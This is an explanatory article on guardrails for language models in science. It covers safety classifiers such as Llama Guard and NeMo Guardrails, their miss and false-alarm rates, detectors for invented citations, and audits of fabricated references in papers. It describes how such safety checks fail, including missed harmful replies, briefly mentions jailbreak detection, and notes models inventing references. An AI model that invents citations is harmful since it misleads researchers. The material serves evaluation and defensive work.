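# Safety and reliability guardrails for large language models used in scientific research

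## What guardrails are and what science asks of them

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies built them mainly as general assistants, and scientists now use the same models to search literature, analyse data, draft papers and plan experiments. A guardrail checks a model's input, output, sources or actions and blocks, corrects or flags whatever breaks a stated requirement. The requirement might be that a reply contains no recipe for a nerve agent, or that every paper in a reference list exists.

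*Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu et al., 2024) defines a guardrail more formally as an algorithm that takes in a set of objects, such as a user's prompt and the model's reply, and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce their risk. Developers can also build safety into the model itself through further training that changes its weights. This requires access to the weights, which the makers of closed models do not give, and changing a rule requires more training. A guardrail can work from outside the model, on its input and output text, so a hospital or laboratory can add one to a model it did not build.

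Dong and colleagues leave accuracy off their list of requirements for guardrails because they regard it as a matter for benchmarks of the model and "arguably not the responsibilities of the guardrails". But they do include hallucination, meaning output stated as fact that is false or unsupported by the sources given, which overlaps with accuracy. They also concede that some duties fall to both the model and the guardrail. This division is acceptable for a shop's chatbot, but in research, accuracy is most of what a guardrail needs to protect.

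### A literature question in a guarded system

Suppose an agronomist asks a research assistant built on a language model whether adding biochar (a kind of charcoal) to soil raises maize yields in dry regions.

The first check runs before the model receives the question. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, a documentation page for its guardrail toolkit, lists the check's usual tasks: detecting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety rules), screening for unsafe content, keeping to permitted topics and masking personal data. The agronomist's question passes. If she had included a farmer's name and phone number, the check could have replaced them with placeholders and let the rest through.

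The system then searches a database of papers and gives the most relevant passages to the model, which uses them to answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. A check at this step can remove passages, such as those from retracted papers, before the model uses them.

Suppose the model's answer states that biochar raised yields in semi-arid trials and cites one of the passages. An entailment check on the output can test whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. If the cited trials took place in the humid tropics, the passage does not support the sentence, and the system can withhold the sentence, show it with a warning or ask the model to try again. Because the check compares the sentence only with the passage, a sentence that accurately repeats the result of a badly run trial will pass.

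Some assistants also run code, query datasets or operate laboratory equipment. For these assistants, the guardrail checks each tool call before it runs and the result afterwards. It might let the assistant read a dataset of yields but not overwrite it. Tool calls can come at any point in the process, and the literature search is itself a tool call.

In the last stage, a person reads the answer and anything the checks flagged, then decides whether to rely on it. NVIDIA's scheme has no human stage. Its five kinds of check cover input, retrieval, tool calls, output and the course of the dialogue, and NVIDIA notes that input and output checks are the most common. Retrieved sources seem to get less attention, even though a literature answer depends on them.

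### Llama Guard: classification against a written policy

Llama Guard, from Meta, is a guard model, which is a separate model that classifies the inputs or outputs of another. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) made the first version by fine-tuning a small language model on prompts and replies that Meta's in-house testers had labelled as safe or unsafe. They used three quarters of the 13,997 labelled items for training.

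Each time the guard model runs, its prompt contains a written policy that plainly describes what each numbered category allows and forbids, an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required output format. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from the zoo. The question is safe, but the reply is unsafe because it falls under criminal planning.

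Since the policy is part of the prompt, users can rewrite it. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to follow the policy as written, rather than a general notion of harm, by taking some of the unsafe training examples, deleting the violated categories from the policy and relabelling the examples "safe". They then tested the model on examples that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its original policy, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the prompt and 0.872 with a few examples added, compared with 0.856 for OpenAI's own tool. A laboratory could in principle write a category for unsupported causal claims, but the model may not know enough to apply it. Inan and colleagues warn that it may misjudge subjects beyond its training data.

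Llama Guard 4, the most recent version that Meta documents, dates from 29 April 2025, according to the model-hosting site Hugging Face (2025). Meta has since released models under the name Muse, which it lists beside the Llama family on *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, its developer page for a companion jailbreak detector. The model card, Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, sets out fourteen hazard categories, from violent crimes to the abuse of code interpreters. Only two, defamation and elections, concern false statements. An invented citation falls under none of the fourteen, but the category for specialised advice covers medical advice whether or not it is correct, so it could flag a sound answer to a clinical researcher.

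Any check of this kind makes two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of bad items that it lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of acceptable items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad, so it measures how far a user can trust a flag. On Meta's own English test set, Llama Guard 4 missed 31% of bad replies and flagged 11% of acceptable ones. For seven other languages, the miss rate was 57% and the false alarm rate was 3%.

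Meta's card does not report precision, and a figure from a test set would not transfer anyway, because precision depends on how common violations are where the check is used. Suppose an assistant writes 10,000 replies, 100 of which break the policy. At the English rates, the check catches 69 of these but also flags 1,089 of the 9,900 acceptable replies. Only 69 of the 1,158 flags are correct, a precision of 6%. If half of the replies broke the policy, the check's precision would be 86%. In a laboratory where harmful requests are rare, most flags will therefore be false alarms, and people soon learn to ignore them.

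Error rates also vary with the test. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* documentation reports that the previous version, Llama Guard 3, had a false alarm rate of 2.8% on one set of test prompts, XSTest, and 12.6% on another, OR-Bench. In *Llama Protections*, Meta advises developers to combine Llama Guard with other guardrails.

### NeMo Guardrails: programmable dialogue rules

*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes an NVIDIA toolkit that sits between the user and the model. Developers write rules for the conversation in a small programming language called Colang. When a message arrives, the toolkit prompts a language model to reduce it to a short standard description of what the user wants, and includes the developer's most similar examples in the prompt as a guide. If the description matches a rule, the rule determines the next step, such as telling a user who asks a political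 question that the assistant cannot answer. If no rule matches, the language model proposes the next step itself and then writes the reply.

The toolkit's rules are exact, but it matches messages to them inexactly because it relies on a language model and a measure of text similarity. Dong and colleagues likewise say that its effectiveness depends on the quality of the similarity search.

NeMo Guardrails also comes with ready-made safety checks. In one, called an entailment check, a language model reads the retrieved passage and the draft reply and answers yes or no on whether the passage supports the reply. Rebedea and colleagues tested it on a set in which half the answers were supported and the other half were near-copies that a model had reworded to remove that support. The check was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another test, input and output moderation together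 blocked close to 99% of harmful requests and 2% of helpful ones, while the model alone stopped 93% of the harmful ones. However, the researchers had picked the prompts with the highest harmfulness scores, and scientific requests such as a toxicologist's questions about lethal doses are rarely so easy to classify.

The toolkit is still under active development. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 0.21.0, which Gitpedia dates to 12 March 2026, introduced an optional engine that runs input and output checks in parallel. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes the toolkit as part of the company's OpenShift AI platform. In version 0.24.1, the latest in the *Release Notes*, a check can return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform the text. The notes also record a fix to the toolkit's checking service, which now returns an error when it cannot run the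 checks a user requested, instead of silently returning a pass.

### A framework for science

Llama Guard and NeMo Guardrails both came out of work on conversational systems. In *Challenges in Guardrailing Large Language Models for Science*, Pantha, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2024) argue that such general guardrails are insufficient for research. Scientific findings go out of date, and a model may state old ones with full confidence. Studies contradict one another, and the right advice can depend on context. For example, farming advice that suits a temperate region can ruin a crop in an arid one. Researchers must also credit their sources, which chatbot users seldom need to do.

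Their framework has four dimensions: trustworthiness, ethics and bias, safety, and legal matters. They sort fourteen guardrails within these dimensions by how much adaptation each needs for scientific use.

| Guardrail | What it should do | Adaptation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Check outputs against established sources | Little |
| Uncertainty identification | Show where an output is uncertain | Little |
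| Consistency | Keep information the same across outputs | Little |
| Fairness | Prevent biased or prejudiced outputs | Little |
| Robustness | Withstand jailbreaks and unfamiliar inputs | Little |
| Harmfulness detection | Detect toxic or malicious output | Little |
| Privacy | Safeguard personal information | Little |
| Compliance | Keep to legal, ethical and institutional guidelines | Little |
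| Attribution | Credit the original sources | Refinement |
| Hallucination identification | Recognise inaccurate or fabricated information | Refinement |
| Societal impact | Consider the wider effects of outputs | Refinement |
| Time sensitivity | Reflect the latest findings | Major development |
| Knowledge contextualization | Fit answers to the field, region and study conditions | Major development |
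| Intellectual property and copyright | Track ownership and flag protected or patentable material | Major development |

The table has no separate row for conflicting findings because Pantha and colleagues treat them under knowledge contextualization. They also match most of the guardrails to methods, which they group as white-box, grey-box or black-box by how much access to the model's internals each requires. They discuss SciGuard, an existing system that screens requests to scientific models for misuse.

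Pantha and colleagues report no experiments. They based the framework's sorting on published work and their own judgement, and they leave testing in real scientific applications to future work. The three levels of adaptation are therefore hypotheses, and some of them are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper.

Compliance is the oddest case. Pantha and colleagues describe a tool that compares a research proposal with existing studies and grant programmes, to prevent duplication and find funding. They place compliance among the guardrails that need little change, yet they write that "no guardrail dimensions exist yet that address this problem". The tool is also closer to a search engine than to a check, since it recommends things and blocks nothing.

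Robustness is also in the first group, although none of the six tools in a table in the same paper, taken from a survey of general guardrails, is marked as providing it. Llama Guard is marked as handling hallucination, but the original policy of Inan and colleagues has no category for that. On fairness, Pantha and colleagues argue that bias in science differs from the demographic bias that general tools screen for, and lies in flawed methods, over-represented hypotheses and the tendency of journals to publish positive results. A filter for prejudiced language would detect none of these, so the low estimate of the work needed is hard to reconcile with their own account.

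The boundaries between guardrails also matter, because one error can involve several of them. A reference to a nonexistent paper is a failure of verification, attribution and hallucination identification, but the framework rates verification as nearly ready for science and the other two as needing refinement.

One reasonable view is that existing guardrails carry over to science unchanged, and that science mostly adds new requirements, such as keeping up with the literature. Much of what a guardrail does doesn't depend on the subject. Software that finds phone numbers in customer emails, for example, will also find them in a laboratory notebook. The opposing view is that the requirement behind a check can change even when its mechanism still works. "Harmful", "private" and "biased" mean different things in a virology laboratory or a peer review than in customer service, so a check based on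 the old meanings will miss things it should catch and flag people it shouldn't. Finding out which view is closer to the truth requires measuring how each guardrail's miss and false alarm rates change when the material is scientific.

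## Checking that cited papers exist

Pantha and colleagues rate verification as nearly ready for scientific use. Its simplest form is the reference checker, a program that tests whether each work in a reference list exists. This ought to be one of the easiest factual checks in science, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't, and databases index most of the literature. Checking whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it is a separate and harder task.

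Without a search tool, a language model asked for references writes text that looks like a reference. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 19.9% and 91.4% of such references were invented in experiments from 2023 to 2025. Assistants that search first can prevent most invented references with ordinary code. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes a design in which the system labels each paper it retrieves and the model cites only those labels. A script rejects any label that isn't in the retrieved set, then fills in the full references. Tay ran 100 references from two tools of this kind, Consensus and Undermind, through a checker. It flagged seven, all of which were real papers with faulty records. The test was small and informal, but it suggests that most invented references come from chatbots used without such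 a safeguard. An editor who receives a finished manuscript can't see which kind of tool the authors used, so the references need checking.

### From reference list to verdict

A checker first has to extract the references from the paper. An author's source files usually list each reference separately, but a PDF contains only text laid out on pages, so software has to work out where each reference starts and stops. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found in *HalluCitation Matters* that GROBID, a common extraction program, sometimes recovered only about 10 references from a list of 50 that ran over several pages. They used text-recognition software to isolate the list, then used GROBID only to parse each entry into authors, title, year and so on.

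The next step is to look up the reference, and *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) sets out a full procedure for this. If the reference has a DOI (a permanent identifier that publishers register for an article), the checker looks it up and compares the registered title with the cited one, since an invented reference can carry another paper's DOI. It does the same for identifiers from arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, but checks the titles of both the first and latest versions because authors can rename their preprints. If neither identifier confirms the reference, the checker searches for it in two large indexes, Crossref and OpenAlex.

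The search returns near matches, which the checker has to score. Sakai and colleagues use

similarity = 1 − d / L,

where d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one title into the other, and L is the length of the longer title. They send a reference for manual checking if no title in the databases scores 0.9 or more. İlter accepts a match at 85% and calls anything from 50% to 85% partial. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool with a composite score, which counts 80 and over as verified and under 60 as probably invented.

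A cited title can score high on similarity even when no paper with that title exists. Suppose a manuscript cites "Biochar and maize yields in humid regions", and the only real paper has "arid" in place of "humid". The titles differ by three character edits and the longer one has 41 characters, so their similarity is 0.93 and the reference would pass on that score alone. İlter also requires every substantive word of five or more letters in the cited title to have a close counterpart in the record. The record has no close counterpart for "humid", so the reference fails.

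İlter's procedure runs a second search for references that are still unconfirmed, this time also comparing the surnames of the first three authors. A person reviews any that remain unconfirmed. Throughout, the procedure separates "not found" from "not checked", because a database may block automated queries or an entry may be too garbled to search. Treating a failed lookup as proof of invention will cause real papers to be labelled as fabricated.

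### How many published references are invented

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar checker on 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They first searched by title alone, which matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a small language model to remove entries that weren't academic works, such as news articles, which left 2.33% unmatched. Extracting the titles again more carefully reduced this to 1.54%. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the rest.

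Some of the references still unmatched after these checks are real works that no database lists. The unmatched share was stable until late 2022, before language models were in wide use, so Zhao and colleagues treat that level as the checker's ordinary error and count only the rise above it as invented. For example, if 1% of references had always gone unmatched and the figure rose to 1.4%, the estimate would be 0.4%. The method gives a rate for a whole archive but can't show whether a particular reference is invented.

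| Archive | Contents | References examined | Estimated share invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and humanities | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Peer-reviewed biomedical papers (10% sample) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

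Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers across the four archives contained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trends lasted to the end of the year. Most of the affected papers contain only a few. On arXiv, the share of papers with at least half their references unmatched rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share with up to a tenth unmatched rose by 3.6 points. If no more than a tenth of a paper's references are invented, a reviewer who spot-checks five will probably find nothing wrong.

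Existing safeguards catch few invented references. By August 2025, the share of references that were invented had reached 2.2% in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected, about 4.5 times the share in accepted manuscripts. Moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they were probably rejecting these papers for other faults. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv were in manuscripts that moderators accepted. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

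In a research letter published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, Maxim Topaz and colleagues compared references with the records their identifiers pointed to. If the two didn't match, the team searched for the cited title in four databases and called the reference fabricated only if none of them had it. According to *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, the team checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers remained uncorrected.

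Both audits show a steep rise in fabricated references, but their estimates of the rate differ widely. Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. At about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 0.013% of references, a twentieth of what Zhao and colleagues estimate for the same archive. Much of the gap probably comes from which references were checked. Topaz's team left out those without PubMed identifiers, as Practical Neurology notes, and an invented paper is less likely to have one. The team found that 91% of its positive findings were correct but didn't measure how many fabrications it missed, so its figure is best treated as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues also call their estimate conservative, but it would include any growth in citations to real works that databases don't index.

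Neither audit proves that a language model wrote a given reference. Topaz's team names paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, as another possible source. But Zhao and colleagues find more invented references in papers whose wording suggests AI assistance, which supports the view that language models are a major cause.

### When the checker is wrong

İlter developed this procedure because an earlier one failed. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. A reader's question about the numbers prompted a recheck, and İlter withdrew the figure in a correction published in November.

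The original program read the references from PDFs. When extraction dropped the space after a DOI, the program treated the text that followed as part of the DOI, and the lookup failed. The program recovered no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. İlter traced the 939 citations that it had classed as phantoms and found that none was invented. The new audit automatically confirmed 652 of them as real works. Another 208 matched no reference in the papers and were probably scraps of tables and captions.

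İlter instead read the authors' source files and found that 13 of the 9,012 references that could be checked were fabricated (0.14%, 95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%). That interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes that references are independent and 11 of the 13 fabricated ones came from two papers. An AI assistant also helped prepare the verdicts, and no second reviewer checked them. But these weaknesses are small compared with an error of more than a hundredfold.

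Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric references, which recombine parts of real publications. One cites Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, with its correct arXiv identifier but an invented author list and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A checker that only tested whether the identifier exists would pass it. The first automatic pass put eight of the 13 fabrications in the "partial match" category, where they look like sloppy citations of real work, and the author comparison identified only two of the nine chimeric references. The old program flagged hundreds of real papers and missed every fabrication.

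Current tools also make both errors. In July 2026, Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 104 hand-checked references, 33 faulty and 71 sound.

| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 39% |
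| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 28% |

The references came from only three documents, and "faulty" included real papers with a wrong DOI or venue, so the exact figures won't apply to other material. Still, even the tool with the fewest false alarms flagged more than a quarter of the correct references. Badalova and Mayr attribute the false alarms partly to poor extraction from PDFs and gaps in the databases.

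*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) separates these causes better, in a larger test of 2,526 reference entries, some real and some corrupted in one of 14 ways. The checkers received the entries already split into fields, which rules out extraction errors, yet they still wrongly flagged between 4% and 70% of the real entries. A simple DOI lookup had the lowest false alarm rate but caught only 22% of the corrupted entries. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from memory, caught 92% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the real ones.

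Access to databases raised the share of bad entries that Sonnet caught to 99%, but it also raised the false alarm rate to 43%. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned nothing, and real papers are routinely missing from one database or another. Kim and colleagues caught 99% with a false alarm rate of about 4% by running a rule-based checker first and passing only its uncertain cases to a language model with lookup tools. They regard this result as an upper bound on performance because they developed the rule-based checker alongside the test.

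Checks are least reliable on the newest papers, which is a drawback for a guardrail meant for science. A model knows little or nothing published after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data effectively ends, so it may mistake an unfamiliar paper for an invented one. GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41% on the main test to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025. Databases also lag behind new work, so looking a paper up doesn't always show whether it exists.

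Part of the disagreement between tools comes from different definitions of hallucination. Citing a real paper with the wrong conference is an error, but people differ on whether it counts as a hallucination. Kim and colleagues show that the choice of definition changes which tool ranks first.

### What a flag is worth

Invented references are rare, so most flags are false alarms, as with Llama Guard. Suppose that 39 of every 10,000 references are invented, the rate Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv, and that a checker catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones. It catches 37 of the 39 and also flags about 100 of the 9,961 real references. That makes about 137 flags, of which only 27% are right. In general,

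precision = c × p / (c × p + f × (1 − p)),

where p is the share of references that are invented, c the share of those that the checker catches and f its false alarm rate. With the same checker, precision would be 65% at SSRN's estimated rate of 1.91% and 12% at İlter's 0.14%. For half the flags on arXiv to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.37%.

No tool in either comparison comes close to even the 1% in the example. At arXiv's rate, roughly one in ten flags from the two-stage combination in *HALLMARK* would be correct. For RefChecker, with the error rates that Badalova and Mayr measured, it would be fewer than one in a hundred. Manual checks of real papers have given similar results. Sakai and colleagues flagged 2,950 of 17,842 papers from language-processing conferences and confirmed invented references in 295 of the flagged papers. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026)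 describes an audit of computing-education papers that began with 464 candidate references and confirmed 30 as invented.

Errors in checking individual references add up across a whole paper. A typical conference paper has about 40 references. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of real references, and its errors are independent, about a third of papers whose references are all real will get at least one flag, so a conference can't reject papers just for being flagged.

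A conference can use the number of flags to decide which papers to check first. In Sakai and colleagues' data, 5% of papers with one flag contained an invented reference, compared with 41% of papers with three flags and all ten papers with nine or more. But papers with only one or two flags accounted for about two thirds of the confirmed cases, so a conference that checked only heavily flagged papers would miss most of them.

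False alarms do less harm when authors check their own manuscripts before submission, because each one takes only a few minutes to resolve and the author probably knows the paper in question. When a conference or journal runs the same program, each flag is an accusation against a named person, as Kim and colleagues point out, and someone has to investigate it. Checking before submission is therefore easier to justify than automatic rejection afterwards.

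### arXiv's sanctions

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, announced on X that arXiv would ban authors for one year if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a language model's output. This evidence includes invented references and remarks the model left in the text, such as a note to replace made-up data with real results. After the ban, arXiv would take an author's papers only once a peer-reviewed venue had accepted them.

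Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, later described a somewhat more lenient practice to CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and the peer-review condition applies in "a number of cases", typically until the author has submitted three peer-reviewed papers. arXiv identifies suspect papers through a detection algorithm and reader complaints. It usually holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed.

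The high standard of proof makes sense because checkers are often wrong, but it means people must judge each case. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that arXiv could do this for the thousands of affected manuscripts it receives each year. He argued that if arXiv imposes penalties in only a few cases, the threat will deter little. The standard may also let chimeric references through, since an author can plausibly blame a faulty record or a bad memory.

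There is little evidence so far on whether the sanctions work. arXiv does not appear to have published the number of suspensions, and Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025, nine months before the announcement. Submissions have kept growing. Gault (2026) reported in October that arXiv had begun to limit them because moderators were struggling to keep up, and Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) put that month's total at about 42,000 papers. Those figures don't measure how many references are fake. Repeating Zhao and colleagues' count on papers submitted since May 2026 would be a better test, although fake references could also have fallen because chatbots now search before they cite.

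## Checking that claims follow from sources, proofs and code

A real paper with a valid identifier may still not support the sentence that cites it, so a checker has to compare the claim with what the source reports. Other research claims rest on a proof, the code that computed a number or an experiment. Programs can check the proof and rerun the code, but these checks fail in different ways from checks of text.

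### Splitting an answer into claims

Most claim checkers for text work in four steps. A language model splits the answer into single claims, each of which can be true or false by itself. A search program finds the passages that bear on each claim, unless the answer already cites some. An entailment check then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or neither. Finally, the checker computes

supported share = supported claims / all claims.

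Suppose the agronomist's assistant replies, "Biochar raised maize yields by 20% in a semi-arid trial. It did so by helping the soil hold more water, and the benefit lasted at least five years." The answer contains five claims in two sentences and cites a real paper about a three-season trial.

| Claim | What the paper reports | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Biochar raised maize yields in a semi-arid trial | Yields were higher on treated plots | Supported |
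| The rise was 20% | 9% on average, and 20% in the best season | Contradicted |
| Treated soil held more water | Treated soil held more water | Supported |
| The extra water caused the rise | The extra water "may have contributed" | Neither |
| The benefit lasted at least five years | The trial ended after three seasons | Neither |

Two of the five claims are supported, or 40%. A reference checker would pass the whole answer because the paper is real. The claim about the cause drops the paper's "may". This is the most typical problem in scientific writing, where the source is on topic but supports only a weaker claim. A crude check would also pass the 20% figure because that number appears in the paper.

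The share depends on how the model splits the text. If it had listed "the trial took place in a semi-arid region" as a separate claim, the share would have risen to three out of six without any change to the answer. The share also weights every claim equally, although the agronomist may care mainly about the size of the effect. Seeing the verdict on each claim is more useful to her than seeing the percentage.

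The chance of at least one error grows with the number of verdicts, as it does with the number of entries in a reference list. A check that is right 80% of the time, like the one Rebedea and colleagues tested, would get all five verdicts right only about a third of the time if its errors were independent.

### How well cited answers hold up

OpenScholar is the best-known system built to answer questions about the scientific literature with checkable citations. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) first described it in a preprint, *OpenScholar*, and *Nature* published a version in February 2026. According to the abstract that infoDOCKET (2026) reproduces, the system finds relevant passages in 45 million open-access papers and writes its answer from them. It also criticises and revises its drafts to improve their accuracy and citations.

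The team tested OpenScholar on ScholarQABench, a set of 2,967 expert-written questions and 208 long answers in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. OpenAI's GPT-4o invented 78% to 90% of its citations, while OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts. The University of Washington (2026) reports that 16 scientists preferred OpenScholar's answers to expert-written ones 51% of the time, though a reader can prefer an answer without checking its sources.

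Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* quotes the paper as saying that most of the real citations from the other models were "not substantiated by the corresponding abstracts". The full text may have supported some of the claims, but a tool that only removes invented references would still have left most of the problem in place.

In *Zero hallucinated citations*, Koellinger and Ugot ran 100 of the benchmark's questions on models newer than GPT-4o. GPT-5.2 invented 59% of the papers it cited and Claude Opus 4.6 invented 62%, while their own product, SciWeave, invented none. Because they were testing their own tool, someone else needs to repeat the comparison. They also report higher citation recall (the share of statements that the citations fully support) and citation precision (the share of citations that support their statement) for SciWeave. These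 two measures are better indicators of whether the answers can be trusted than the count of invented papers.

Developers have begun to build OpenScholar into larger systems. *Medea* describes an agent for finding drug treatments that first uses a language model to score each retrieved paper for relevance and type of study. Only the papers that pass go to OpenScholar. This step matters because an entailment check does not distinguish weak studies from strong ones. OpenScholar's developers say that such systems cannot fully automate literature synthesis (Nature Asia, 2026).

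### Weighing several results at once

An entailment check usually gives a verdict on one passage, but researchers often have to decide how far a set of related but imperfect results should change their view of a hypothesis. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this task using published biological data. A typical hypothesis is that a drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one cancer cell line. The model receives up to 16 results from related experiments, such as the same drug in other cells, and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. The result of a separate experiment, which the model is not shown, determines whether the hypothesis is true.

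Given one true and one false hypothesis, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the true one higher about 74% and 75% of the time. But their stated probabilities were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time, mostly because they were too low. This may be partly because the test was built so that half of the hypotheses were true. In a real screen, most drugs probably don't affect most genes, so low probabilities would be sensible. Telling the models to start from 50% made their probabilities modestly more accurate but their rankings worse.

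Less excusably, the models changed their probabilities more after each result than the outcomes justified, and the order of the results affected their conclusions. In the drug data, they also gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work by the same mechanism, although biologists consider those results highly relevant.

Igoe and colleagues then trained a smaller open model on 96,000 hypotheses from three areas of biology. The best version ranked true hypotheses above false ones 82% of the time. When they trained it on two areas and tested it on the third, its probabilities stayed on roughly the right scale, but it largely lost its ability to rank hypotheses. A check that weighs evidence may therefore need training data from each field that uses it.

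### Why two hallucination detectors disagree

In *SciTrust 2.0*, Herron, Yin and Wang (2025) ran two automatic detectors on the same seven models' answers to open-ended science questions. The models are now out of date, but the results are still good evidence about the detectors. The table gives the chemistry results and each model's average score from GPT-4o, which judged the answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

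| Model | Flagged by SelfCheckNLI | Flagged by Lynx-8B | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.04% | 38.85% | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 22.57% | 90.56% | 0.78 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45.07% | 60.97% | 0.64 |
| FORGE-L | 44.91% | 85.97% | 0.49 |
| SciGLM-6B | 51.34% | 73.10% | 0.31 |
| Darwin1.5-7B | 49.81% | 73.19% | 0.31 |
| Galactica-120B | 53.76% | 67.84% | 0.30 |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the second-lowest hallucination rate according to SelfCheckNLI and the highest according to Lynx-8B. The gap between its two rates means the detectors disagreed on at least 68% of its answers.

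SelfCheckNLI checks whether a model contradicts itself. It has the model answer the same question several times, and a small entailment classifier estimates the probability that each new answer contradicts the original. If the average is above 0.35, the original counts as a hallucination. The method needs no source or known correct answer, but it can't catch an error that the model repeats every time, such as a wrong melting point learned from a faulty web page.

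Lynx-8B is a language model trained to judge whether a text supports an answer. Herron and colleagues gave it the benchmark's reference answer as that text. Lynx-8B can catch a repeated error, because the wrong melting point conflicts with the reference, but it can also flag a true statement that the reference omits. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers from review articles, so "unsupported" can mean only that GPT-4o didn't mention the point.

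That may have happened to Claude, since GPT-4o gave its answers the second-highest score while Lynx-8B flagged nine in ten of them. Herron and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They had scientists rate some of the questions and reference answers but didn't compare the detectors' results with human judgments, so neither percentage can be taken as the true rate.

A laboratory choosing a detector would do better to label a few hundred answers from its own field by hand and measure each detector's miss and false alarm rates on them. In everyday use there is no reference answer, so a detector like Lynx-8B would have to rely on retrieved passages, and any gap in the search would cause more false alarms.

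### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a much stricter check. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, people or AI models write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and from what has already been proved. Other programs can recheck the proof independently (de Moura, *Lean*). The kernel applies the same check whether a language model or a professor wrote the proof, and it rejects a plausible argument that has a gap.

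De Moura's slides define a number n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. To prove that 3 is odd, it is enough to supply k = 1, and the kernel confirms that 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

Now suppose someone types 2k + 2 by mistake. The statement "4 is odd" then has a valid proof, again with k = 1, and Lean accepts it. The proof is correct, but the definition no longer means what its author intended. Real cases can be subtler. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning. A theorem whose assumptions contradict one another is also easy to prove, but no case satisfies its assumptions.

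A reader's comment on Cook (2026), *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, points out that verification doesn't answer "did I write down the right thing?" The reader expects this problem to shrink as proofs become easier to produce, because people can then more readily revise a statement and try again.

AxiomProver, an AI tool from the start-up Axiom, translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies every step, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). The checker examines only the Lean version, so if the translation drops a condition, the checker will certify a proof of a different theorem.

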